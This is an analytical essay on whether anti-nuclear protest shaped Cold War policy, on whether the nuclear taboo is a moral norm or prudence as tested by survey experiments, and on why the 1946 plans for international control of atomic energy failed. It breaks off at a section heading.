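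Many people joined the movement. CND's marches to and from Aldermaston, the site of Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, drew as many as 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. Pacifists sailed into test zones. In polls from 1957 and 1958, 63 percent of Americans favoured a test ban and 76 percent of Britons backed an agreement to end tests. Majorities in countries including Norway, France and Brazil thought that testing hydrogen bombs would harm future generations.

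### The historians' evidence

Three scholars have tried to find out whether any of this influenced governments, and they rely on different kinds of evidence. The historian Lawrence Wittner wrote a trilogy on the movement, *The Struggle Against the Bomb*. Its second volume, *Resisting the Bomb*, draws on the files of peace groups and formerly top-secret government records. The third adds documents from Western Europe and former communist countries, according to an account of a talk he gave at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. Such records can show that officials worried about protest in papers they did not expect the public to read. It is harder to tell from them how much protest mattered compared with officials' other concerns, especially when the historian has gone looking for protest.

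The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf addressed this difficulty with statistics. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) analysed several possible causes of American willingness to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War and found that protest was a significant one. There were few such decisions to count, so he supported the result with case studies, published as a book the same year. His later summary, *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf, 2018), concluded that protest can put arms control on the agenda and help a treaty through the Senate, but has little influence on the terms once serious negotiations begin. Knopf had organised for the nuclear freeze as a student, so he had no obvious reason to play down what protest achieved.

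In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers to study the Soviet side. He argues that networks of scientists and physicians sometimes played a crucial role in moderating Soviet policy by bringing information and ideas into a closed society. His evidence fills a large gap, but it needs careful reading. For example, he found a 1972 report particularly valuable, but in it the head of the Soviet Pugwash group was trying to justify continued government support, so he had good reason to exaggerate his influence.

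### The moratorium of 1958

The Eisenhower administration did not want to stop nuclear testing. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told the president in early 1956 that the United States should test whenever it had an idea ready to try. *Why Today's Peace Activists Should Not Be Discouraged* (Wittner, 2008) traces how that position gave way. In September 1956, while the Democratic candidate Adlai Stevenson was campaigning for a halt to tests, Eisenhower ordered a study of a test ban, citing public concern about radiation as a reason. Other officials opposed the idea, and it came to nothing. The following June, Eisenhower told the physicist Edward Teller and other supporters of testing that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms".

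In March 1958 Dulles learned from the CIA that the Soviet Union was about to suspend its nuclear tests. He proposed that Eisenhower first promise to stop American testing after that year's series, saying he felt "desperately the need for some important gesture" to influence world opinion. Strauss and the Defense Department opposed the idea, and Eisenhower did not act on it. Eisenhower thought that testing was "not evil" but that people had come to believe it was.

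The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests on 31 March. A month later, Dulles reported that his advisers on testing expected only slight military gains from more tests and feared the political losses might leave the United States morally isolated. Eisenhower agreed the next morning. In August he announced that the United States would suspend testing on 31 October and begin negotiating a treaty.

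These events can be read as a Soviet success. One American arms control official recalled that "the Russians boxed us in". Washington had withstood years of petitions, marches and hostile polls, but it changed course about a month after the Soviet announcement. It also gave up little, because it could finish that year's tests first.

But the Soviet halt embarrassed the United States only because so many people already wanted the tests to end. If nobody had minded fallout, Eisenhower could have kept testing and let the Soviet Union fall behind. Dulles had also proposed a halt before the Soviet announcement, although he knew the announcement was coming. Knopf adds that Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own ideas, such as "Atoms for Peace", and that protest made a halt to testing the priority. The moratorium is strong evidence that protest can influence policy when a rival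 government exploits that protest. The moratorium lasted until late 1961, when the Soviet Union and then the United States resumed testing.

### The test ban of 1963

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Wilson Center reports that Wittner credits public pressure for Kennedy's decision to sign it. Tannenwald also gives the movement a large share of the credit, and points out that governments had never before banned the testing of a weapon.

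The rival account starts with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both superpowers into looking for something they could agree on. Both also wanted to make it harder for other countries to develop the bomb. They gave up little by signing the treaty, because it let them keep testing underground.

Either protest or the difficulty of verification could explain the treaty's exception for underground tests. Protest would explain why the treaty stopped the tests that spread fallout and allowed the ones that mostly did not. But even governments that cared only about slowing the arms race had a technical reason to draw the line there. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but could not reliably tell underground explosions from earthquakes, and they had failed to agree on inspections. Protest probably better explains why governments had been negotiating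 about tests for five years, and the missile crisis why they finally settled.

A test ban also required Soviet agreement, so Soviet policy needs explaining too. Abrams (2001), reviewing Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, credits the book with tracing in detail how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, came to accept a ban. Abrams also says that Evangelista compares the influence of groups such as Pugwash with other explanations at each stage. Wittner's broad claim about public pressure lacks such a comparison.

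Contamination fell sharply in the years after the treaty, according to an article from the reference publisher EBSCO. This benefited public health, but it also lost the movement much of its support, because campaigners had taught people to fear contamination in milk and the tests now continued out of sight. Peace Magazine describes a sharp decline in protest from the mid-1960s, as exhausted activists stopped campaigning and much of the public came to believe that the nuclear danger had passed. Other activists joined the campaign against the Vietnam War, which *Nuclear Protest Movements*, an encyclopedia article, dates to early 1965. Both superpowers continued to test and build nuclear weapons.

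### The neutron bomb

The neutron bomb briefly revived the issue before the second great wave. The American military wanted it mainly for use against Soviet tanks in Europe, which meant persuading allies to accept it on their territory. Western European critics and the Soviet Union, which had its own reasons to fear the bomb, described it as a weapon that killed people and spared buildings.

Before ordering production of the bomb, Carter wanted the allies to share responsibility by agreeing to deploy it. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, faced strong opposition in his own party and did not want his country to be the only one on the continent to accept it. In April 1978 Carter announced that he was deferring production.

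Protest had a limited, indirect effect on the decision. Carter was uneasy about the weapon himself, and his plan depended on governments that each wanted another to go first. Those governments hesitated partly because they expected trouble from their voters. The effect did not last long. Reagan ordered production in 1981, although the United States kept the weapons on its own soil.

### The freeze and the Euromissiles

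In December 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe, the Pershing II and a ground-launched cruise missile, while offering to negotiate with Moscow. The Soviet Union had been deploying its own new missile, the SS-20. Large protest movements grew in West Germany, Britain and other countries due to receive the American missiles, where people worried that a nuclear war might be fought on their soil.

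The American campaign instead called for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal came from Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst. Kemper's *More Than a FREEZE* describes how she put it to more than 600 peace activists in 1979 and founded her own research institute that year. The proposal was easy to understand, and because it was "mutual" and "verifiable", people could support it without trusting the Soviet Union. It also united groups that disagreed about much else. The campaign first won resolutions in towns and states, then turned to Congress.

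In 1983 America's Catholic bishops added religious authority to the debate. In a 2010 interview about *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald recalled that they had been quite influential in declaring the use of nuclear weapons immoral, and deterrence acceptable only as a temporary step towards abolition. Officials could not easily dismiss the bishops as Soviet sympathisers, as they tried to do with other critics. Years later Edwin Meese, Reagan's counsellor, still described the European movement as "Soviet-inspired and Soviet-funded".

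The freeze never became policy. A freeze resolution failed in the Republican-led Senate in 1983. Democrats passed one in the House of Representatives that year, but it did not bind the president. Kemper notes that the Democrats wanted above all to get Reagan out of office, while the campaign wanted a freeze whoever was president.

Knopf argues that the freeze movement still changed what the administration did. Reagan had wanted to complete a huge modernisation of American nuclear forces before negotiating, but pressure from the movement led him to start talks with the Soviets earlier than he intended. Knopf's claim is only about timing, so it is compatible with the view that Reagan always meant to bargain once he was stronger.

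The timing suggests that the allies did more than the American freeze campaign to bring about talks on the missiles in Europe. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* recounts how West European leaders pressed for talks in early 1981. Secretary of State Alexander Haig wanted to satisfy them, while Richard Allen, the national security adviser, and his aides objected to giving in to "blackmail". In May, after a visit from Schmidt, Reagan committed himself to both deploying the missiles and negotiating over them. The American freeze campaign was still small then. Reagan later recalled that Haig had wanted talks partly because support for unilateral disarmament was growing in West Germany and elsewhere in Europe.

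### The INF Treaty

Richard Perle, a Pentagon official hostile to arms control, then persuaded the administration to propose the "zero option". The United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union removed all its intermediate-range ones from Europe and Asia. Haig objected that this was not negotiable, but Perle did not see that as a drawback. Perle recalled that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had hesitated at first because he feared the Soviets would accept. Thomas Graham, an American arms control official, later called the proposal "a formula for stalemate" and said its real purpose was to make sure the deployments went ahead.

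The zero option was also an answer to the protesters. Reagan said it "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", and he announced it in November 1981 at an hour that suited European audiences. That evening, Richard Burt of the State Department told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from her movement's banners. He may have been teasing her, but other officials also explained the proposal as a way to weaken the protests. When the Soviet Union refused, blame for the lack of progress shifted to Moscow, according to an essay published by the Wilson Center. The first American missiles arrived in late 1983, despite the protests.

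The Soviet position changed after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. According to an activist's account in The Nation, he signalled at the 1986 Reykjavík summit that he would accept the zero option. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both sides' ground-launched missiles of this range.

Many people credit Western firmness. President George H. W. Bush boasted in 1992 that his side had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and relied on peace through strength. Kieninger makes a more careful version of this case in his work on George Shultz, who succeeded Haig. Shultz thought an arms build-up had to come before a treaty, because the Soviet Union would not otherwise reduce its SS-20s. This argument is hard to dismiss, because if the European protesters had stopped the deployments in 1983, the United States would have had no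 missiles in Europe to trade away.

But the deployments do not explain the timing. The missiles began arriving in 1983, and the Soviet leaders of the time responded by walking out of the talks. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* adds that Gorbachev and two other prominent Soviet officials denied that American military power had intimidated them. This is weak evidence, since few leaders would admit giving in to threats. Still, the firmness account needs another factor to explain why Gorbachev accepted what his predecessors had refused.

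Brooks and Wohlforth's *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* uses newly released sources to argue that changes in the structure of global production put material pressure on the Soviet Union, and that this pressure influenced its foreign policy much more than scholars had thought. On this view, Gorbachev's "new thinking" about security was largely a response to the costs of competing with the West.

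Evangelista gives ideas from abroad a larger role. Abrams, reviewing his evidence, says that Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests in July 1985 did not come from creative thinking in the Soviet defence and foreign ministries, and was at least partly the work of individuals and international groups. History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?* quotes Gorbachev as saying that his new thinking had absorbed the conclusions and demands of physicians, scientists and antiwar organisations. He had reason to flatter these people, because their support was useful to him abroad. But economic trouble, though it gave him a reason to spend less on weapons, did not require him to stop testing alone or accept an unequal cut in missiles. He needed some idea of what the Soviet Union could safely give up, and the scientists had been supplying such ideas for years.

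Protest therefore probably did more to shape the American offer than to bring about the Soviet acceptance. The offer is an odd exception to Knopf's finding that movements hardly influence the terms of treaties, because officials borrowed the protesters' demand to defeat them and were then bound by it. The evidence supports Kemper's view of the INF Treaty better than Wittner's. Kemper describes the freeze campaign as one of several forces that made the treaty possible, and sees little sense in crediting the victory to either the peace movement or diplomacy. Wittner's conclusion that modern nuclear arms control measures have resulted "primarily" from a worldwide citizens' campaign is too strong for this treaty.

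### Disarmament

Tannenwald conceded in the 2010 interview that there was "no disarmament to speak of" until the end of the Cold War, partly because the people with the best access to governments often did not ask for it. In the forum by Evangelista and colleagues, John Krige recalls that Pugwash's Japanese scientists wanted to abolish nuclear weapons in the 1960s, while the American and Soviet delegates started from deterrence. Evangelista counters that the Soviet delegates did not at first accept the logic of deterrence, and that their American colleagues had to work hard to persuade them. The scientists got governments to listen by suggesting how the superpowers could live more safely with their arsenals.

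The movement also influenced some governments far more than others. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, argues that disarmament activism is much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Andrei Sakharov and other scientists could appeal to their leaders to stop nuclear testing, but they could not build an organization like SANE or CND and threaten those leaders at an election. Evangelista's research shows that Soviet policy was open to outside influence, though that influence came mostly through experts the leadership was willing to hear.

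Even in democracies, activists did not always recognise what they had gained. *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace* describes a movement that clearly lost the battle over the missiles but turned the German public further towards peace. An activist writing in *The Nation* went to a Green Party conference in Germany soon after the superpowers had worked out the INF Treaty, expecting to find people celebrating. Instead, many delegates were confused and uncertain, because they had failed to keep the missiles out in 1983.

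## Is the nuclear taboo a moral norm or only prudence?

The movement against nuclear weapons won little disarmament, so its admirers' best claim is that it helped make the weapons unusable. That claim matters much less if governments would have held back anyway, as sceptics think they would have. Sceptics point to the self-interest of nuclear states and, since 2013, to experiments in which many ordinary citizens say they would support a nuclear strike on a country without nuclear weapons.

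### The case for prudence

A government has several selfish reasons not to use a nuclear weapon. The enemy may have nuclear weapons and retaliate, or it may have an ally with nuclear weapons, as North Korea and North Vietnam did, so even a small strike could lead to a much larger war. The weapon may also be poorly suited to the target, as General Collins thought in Korea. And if a government gains by using nuclear weapons first, others have a reason to copy it. The United States has particular reason to worry about that precedent, because nuclear weapons would help a weaker country offset its advantage in conventional forces.

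None of these reasons covers every war since 1945, but together they cover most, which leaves little for morality to explain. The political scientists Scott Sagan and T. V. Paul therefore speak of a "tradition of non-use" instead of a taboo. As *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) summarises Paul's account, leaders fear for their reputation, partly because they expect the public to disapprove, and so they deter themselves. Each time they hold back, restraint becomes more of a habit. Such a tradition can be strong, but people keep it because it serves them and may drop it when the stakes change, whereas someone who holds a taboo should refuse to use nuclear weapons almost regardless of the consequences.

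Tannenwald does not deny that prudence played a part, but she points out that political and military leaders began to speak of a taboo in the early 1950s, when a tradition of non-use hardly existed. Habit therefore can't explain their inhibition. She also argues that the taboo has a moral core that power and interest cannot fully explain, namely the old principles that soldiers must spare civilians and avoid excessive destruction.

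Those principles did not have to lead to a ban on every use of nuclear weapons. Soldiers had traditionally argued that a weapon is morally neutral and that only a particular use of it can be wrong. On that view, a nuclear strike on a warship far out at sea might be acceptable. The stricter view, that the weapons themselves are forbidden, won after a long struggle. A rationalist can say that it won because it was a Schelling focal point, and this explanation is hard to rule out.

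Tannenwald's other reply is that a taboo can constrain leaders who do not share it, as it did Eisenhower and Dulles in the 1950s and Nixon and Kissinger in 1972. This concedes something to the sceptics, who say that leaders decide by weighing consequences, because a leader who doesn't share the belief treats other people's revulsion as one more consequence to weigh. But the sceptics' account also depends on that revulsion, since Paul's leaders could not fear for their reputation if nobody would think worse of them. The two camps therefore disagree less about leaders than their vocabulary suggests. Their larger disagreement is over whether other people hold the belief, and how firmly.

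### What citizens say they would support

Daryl Press, Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013), a survey experiment on Americans. They gave randomly chosen groups versions of a story that differed in how much better a nuclear strike would work than a conventional one against an important target, so that differences in the answers could be traced to that detail. Willingness to use nuclear weapons rose dramatically as their advantage grew. Most of those who still refused seemed to fear setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. The researchers concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, with few of the characteristics of a taboo.

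Four years later, Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, made the choice much harsher. Pollsters had often asked Americans about Hiroshima, but had not made them choose between the bomb and an invasion, as Truman's government believed it had to. In the survey, which ran in July 2015 with a representative American sample, respondents read a news story in which Iran attacks a US warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress declares war (Stanford News 2017). The president can send troops to march on Tehran, losing about 20,000 American lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end the war.

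In a talk reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan said that 60 percent of respondents approved of using the bomb when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and almost 60 percent approved when it would kill 2 million. Approving of a president's decision is easier than choosing it, but Smetana and colleagues report that more than half of the respondents also said they would prefer the strike.

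This is evidence against the view that Americans hold a moral taboo, and against the view that they at least object to killing civilians. It also doesn't fit the kind of prudence that weighs all the consequences, because a person who did that would care whether 100,000 or 2 million people died. These respondents seem to have weighed the consequences for their own side.

Some scholars replied that Americans were unusual. Dill, Sagan and Valentino tested this in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022) with an experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons, the French and Americans were about equally willing, and the British were consistently the least willing. In all four countries, a majority or close to one would support a nuclear strike if it worked better than the conventional option. Support fell as civilian deaths rose, which is a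 little more reassuring than the American result of 2015. But absolute prohibitions on using nuclear weapons or attacking civilians had little effect on respondents' answers.

In experiments in the United States and India, which he describes in Lawfare, Joshua Schwartz found that people were no less supportive of a nuclear strike by an ally or partner than of one by their own government. Between 37 and 54 percent supported nuclear use even when a foreign country was responsible. American officials had once worried that people abroad would be less supportive. NSC 68, a US policy paper of 1950, predicted that the American public would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, while more people abroad, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that it was just. None of the targets in Schwartz's scenarios had nuclear weapons, so he did not test whether support changes when the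 victim can hit back.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large experiment, which is also the most detailed. In September and October 2024, 2,957 American adults, with nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, read versions of the Iran story on an online survey platform. Continuing the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 American soldiers, depending on the version, and one version gave no number. The bomb would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. The United States would win the war in any case.

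| Expected US deaths if the ground war continues | Support for a strike killing 100,000 | Support for a strike killing 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

More than a fifth of respondents chose the bomb even when only 100 soldiers were at risk. Slovic and colleagues had said beforehand that a rise of this kind would count against a prohibition strong enough to be called a taboo, which seems right if a taboo has to be absolute. Still, about six in seven people refused the bomb when the story didn't mention American deaths, and fewer than half wanted the smaller strike at 20,000 deaths, the figure in the 2015 survey. This suggests that the 2015 majority is less certain than the headlines made it seem. It doesn't show that Americans became more reluctant to use nuclear weapons in nine years, because the 2024 respondents were paid volunteers and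 not a representative sample.

Some of the 2024 answers seem to reflect neither moral principle nor military calculation. Fewer people supported the bomb when it reduced American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than when it reduced them from 8,000 to none, though it saved 8,000 soldiers both times. Support also depended heavily on how punitive people were. Slovic and colleagues counted how many of eight punitive attitudes each person held, such as favouring the death penalty or thinking that some people deserve to suffer. People with at least five were almost five times as likely to choose the bomb as those with one or none. These attitudes explained most of the gap between the parties. Among highly punitive people, 46.7 percent of Democrats and 46.9 percent of Republicans supported the smaller strike. Sceptics who say that the public follows military utility therefore have to accept that the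 desire for revenge also explains a good deal of the support.

### How far the answers depend on the question

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such surveys use invented scenarios without real political stakes or context. Their own experiment used Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons during the 2016 election campaign. Invented scenarios also remove most of the doubt that a president would face. In the Iran scenario of 2024, respondents read that the bomb would hasten the end of the war and, in nearly every version, that no more American soldiers would die. Respondents who mainly feared escalation or a failed strike were thus given reasons not to worry.

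In several studies reviewed by Smetana and colleagues, small changes to the survey scenario also lowered support for nuclear strikes. When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reminded respondents of the ethical and legal rules against attacking civilians, support for bombing the Iranian city fell. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells got a similar result by vividly describing the aftermath of a nuclear blast. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko found little support among Americans, Japanese and South Koreans for nuclear strikes on North Korea, even in retaliation.

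These results only partly support Tannenwald. People who change their minds when reminded of a rule must already have recognised it, so they are not indifferent to it. But a taboo is supposed to work without reminders. In a real crisis the public would hear from lawyers, allies and bishops, and also from officials who wanted to strike and could frame the options to win support. Slovic and colleagues showed how such framing might work. Some respondents were first offered only the bomb that would kill 2 million people. When the researchers added one that would kill 100,000, more of these respondents chose a nuclear strike, because the smaller death toll now looked moderate. But among those who had seen the smaller bomb first, total support hardly changed, from 31.6 to 32.2 percent.

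### Citizens and leaders

A survey of citizens can show how much resistance or encouragement a president might meet at home, but not what the president would do. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2011), a blog on politics and law, suggested that the taboo might be held by elites rather than the public. Virtually nobody in either party in Washington was then seriously discussing the use of nuclear weapons in a preventive war against Iran, although some policymakers had considered preventive nuclear war a good option half a century earlier.

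Later research supports a gap of this kind. Smetana and colleagues cite studies in which elites opposed nuclear strikes even when these would bring major military advantages. War games, in which officials and officers act out a crisis, provide similar evidence. Reid Pauly studied the records of games that American policymakers played during the Cold War and found the players reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none. The games don't prove how the players would behave in office, but their caution is more striking because they knew a strike would have no real consequences.

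The players' reluctance also doesn't prove that they held a moral belief. They could have been thinking of escalation or of their country's reputation, in which case the sceptics' explanation would fit them as well as it fits the public. But the games do challenge the assumption, behind much of the survey research, that findings about citizens also apply to leaders.

Smetana and colleagues examined that step directly, with members of the British Parliament and with British and American government employees who work on policy. Each participant played the national security adviser. In one scenario, Iran had fired nerve agents at American or British bases and killed at least 4,700 troops and 6,100 local civilians. The adviser could recommend a nuclear strike, which had a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons, or a conventional strike, which had a moderate chance. Some participants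 read that 81 percent of the public would support a nuclear response, while others read that support was low.

High public support made participants in every group more willing to back the nuclear strike and more inclined to think that their leader would order it. The effect was weaker when North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon. In that case, the poll still influenced British officials but had no measurable effect on American officials or British parliamentarians. The experiment tested advisers rather than presidents, and the memorandum told them that the government was divided, which made the nuclear option look respectable from the start. Even so, the results weaken the idea that elites will refuse to use nuclear weapons whatever the voters want. Tannenwald's account depends on leaders who listen to the public, but such leaders can also take public support as permission to use nuclear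 weapons.

The opinions of foreigners and of the armed forces also matter. In the 1950s Eisenhower and Dulles worried at least as much about foreign opinion as about American opinion, and surveys of Americans cannot show whether allies would still object. The armed forces would have to carry out the order. In polling that Lawyers, Guns & Money reported after the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in 2025, American troops and veterans were about as likely as other Americans to regard a nuclear attack on a populated area as unlawful. Only 31 percent of those with military training thought the president should be able to launch a nuclear weapon whenever he decides it is necessary. These results are hard to reconcile with the 60 percent approval in 2015, unless many people can think an act unlawful and still approve of it when told it would save American soldiers.

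### The taboo since 2022

On 3 January 2022, the five nuclear powers recognized by the Nonproliferation Treaty jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". SWP (2025), from a German research institute, still quotes this line as the aim of deterrence. Seven weeks after the declaration, Russia invaded Ukraine, and President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen. *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* (MacDonald, 2022), by an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that such threats weaken the taboo without breaking it, because they make nuclear use sound ordinary. MacDonald was somewhat reassured that the United States had not raised its nuclear alert level and had postponed a missile test that Russia might have taken as a provocation.

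Other governments responded by appealing to norms and making threats. American officials warned Russia that it would suffer catastrophic consequences if it used a nuclear weapon. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, declared in Bali that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". China and India, whose trade Russia needed, are also members.

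Russia has not used a nuclear weapon against Ukraine. Freedman (2025) observes in *Europe's Nuclear Deterrent* that Russia has been far more restrained in practice than in rhetoric. When Ukraine and its supporters crossed supposed red lines, Moscow showed its displeasure by non-nuclear means. Freedman thinks it reasonable to suppose that Putin would keep nuclear weapons for an existential threat to the state. This prudential reading may well be correct, but it does not explain why Russia would hold back its many nuclear weapons, including small battlefield ones, until then while it fires thousands of conventional missiles at the same country. Fear of the Western response is part of the reason. But that response would be so severe because other governments regard a small nuclear weapon as different in kind from a large conventional one, a distinction that Dulles tried and failed to remove.

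International law now restricts nuclear weapons more than the nuclear states have accepted. In 1996 the World Court advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in January 2021, makes no exception for that case. As MacDonald notes, the treaty is an attempt to turn the taboo into international law. By March 2022, 86 states had signed it and 53 had ratified it. More have joined since, but no state with nuclear weapons has. The treaty therefore binds only governments that had no nuclear weapons, though it may still discourage use by adding to the number of governments formally committed to condemning it.

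In October 2024 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to Nihon Hidankyo, an organisation of survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The committee credited the survivors' testimony with helping to establish the taboo and warned that the taboo was under pressure. It in effect endorsed Tannenwald's thesis, but the prize is not evidence that the thesis is true.

Agreements between the nuclear powers have meanwhile weakened or expired. Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 2023. In October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered American testing to resume, though his energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. None of this directly concerns first use, and states could keep the taboo without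 limits on their arsenals. But Tannenwald thinks such agreements help sustain the taboo, because each one adds a forum in which a government would have to defend a decision to use nuclear weapons.

New weapons may matter more than lapsed treaties. Nuclear states are investing in precise, low-yield bombs, which would kill fewer civilians than the weapons people picture when they recoil from nuclear war. If restraint depends mainly on how many civilians would die, such bombs weaken it. Tannenwald told Washington Monthly that the most important restraint is that people think of nuclear weapons as different from conventional ones. If she is right, the size of the explosion should not matter. The surveys give this view little support, because respondents became more willing to strike when they expected fewer civilian deaths or better military results.

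### What remains of the case for advocacy

If the sceptics are right that most people will accept a nuclear strike when it protects enough of their own soldiers, then the claim that campaigners taught the public an unconditional horror of nuclear weapons is false, at least for the democracies where researchers have asked. It might once have been true. The experiments began half a century after the large marches against nuclear testing, so we don't know how people who worried then about strontium in their milk would have answered the Iran question.

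Eisenhower and Dulles said in secret meetings that they were acting on what they believed about world opinion, so the claim that campaigners influenced them does not depend on how deep public feeling went. If they overestimated it, the protests had more influence than public feeling warranted. But influence that rests on leaders' beliefs about opinion is fragile. A president who saw a poll showing 60 percent approval would have less to fear than Dulles thought he had.

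Advocates can also claim some credit for the prudential tradition. Sceptics attribute much of the public's reluctance to use nuclear weapons to fear of setting a precedent, but that fear makes sense only if nuclear weapons belong to a different class from conventional ones. The mass movement helped to defend that distinction, though it began too late to have created it.

The sceptics' evidence most weakens the hope that the norm will now last without anyone defending it. If respondents turn against a strike after reading about burned bodies or the laws of war, survivors and campaigners still need to tell people about them, and would have to reach the public and the president's advisers in the few days when a government was deciding whether to strike.

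## Why did international control of the bomb fail, and how did arms control take its place?

The nuclear taboo restrains the use of nuclear weapons but not their possession, and as long as governments own them, an accident or a reckless leader could set them off. Some of the scientists who built the bomb wanted governments to deal with possession first. In 1945 and 1946 they argued that atomic energy endangered all humanity and that an international body had to control it. Governments took up the idea but were deadlocked over it by the end of 1946. About fifteen years later, another group of experts, including some who had taken part in the first effort, asked for much less and got a good part of it.

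### The scientists' campaign

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the first attempt at international control. In 1944 he met separately with Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, so that a later agreement would be possible. They decided to keep the bomb secret and have Bohr watched.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the German refugee James Franck, wrote what became known as the Franck Report. They reasoned that the basic science was known everywhere, so the American monopoly would last only a few years. After that, nobody could defend American cities against a surprise attack, and only an international agreement could make the country safe. They argued that such an agreement would need trust, which the United States would destroy by dropping the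 bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it first on a desert or a barren island, in front of observers from other countries. On 16 June a panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, told the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

After Hiroshima the scientists could argue in public. In November 1945 groups from the project's laboratories formed what soon became the Federation of American Scientists, which sent physicists to lobby Congress and published a bestselling book of essays, *One World or None*. The journalist Norman Cousins wrote that "modern man is obsolete", a line that Inkstick's *After New START, the World Is at Risk of a Nuclear Arms* quotes as typical of the time. The political scientist Daniel Deudney (2024) calls this kind of thinking "one-worldism" in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability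 and Whole Earth Security*.

The federation had its greatest success in domestic policy, where it helped defeat a bill that would have given the armed forces a large part in running atomic energy. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The scientists had also argued that there was no secret worth keeping, but the act forbade sharing nuclear secrets with other countries, even Britain, until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked.

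### The American and Soviet plans

Some senior officials agreed with the scientists. Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, told Truman in September 1945 that Soviet distrust would grow if the United States negotiated with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip". He wanted to approach Moscow directly. Truman chose to work through the United Nations instead, and early in 1946 Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee to prepare an American position. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired its panel of expert advisers, and Oppenheimer supplied most of the physics expertise.

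The report by Acheson and Lilienthal's group, published in March 1946, proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and all the dangerous plants. It rejected the obvious alternative of letting states run their own atomic industries under inspection. A plant that produces fuel for a reactor can also produce explosive for a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions, and governments would compete to evade them. Under international ownership, any government found mining uranium on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and would have plants on their own territory.

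Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that the news made him "quite sick". Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. He presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a very different plan.

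| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Control and inspection | An international authority owns or manages every dangerous activity and inspects the rest | Each state bans the weapons and punishes violations under its own laws; a committee studies further controls |
| Veto | No great power can veto the punishment of a violator | The Security Council veto stays as it is |
| Order of steps | The United States gives up its bombs once control is working, and releases its knowledge in stages | All states destroy their bombs within three months of the ban taking effect |

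The dispute over the veto attracted the most attention but probably mattered least. Acheson thought Baruch's addition was pointless because punishing a great power would mean war regardless of the voting rules, and he expected Moscow to see it as an attempt to make the UN an alliance against the Soviet Union. The order of steps was a harder problem. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and stop its own research while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

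Neither side did much to reduce the other's suspicion. On 1 July, during the talks, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini. Nine days later Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. In 1947 the Soviet Union accepted periodic inspections but still refused international ownership. The commission reported deadlock in 1948, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

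### Framing or mistrust

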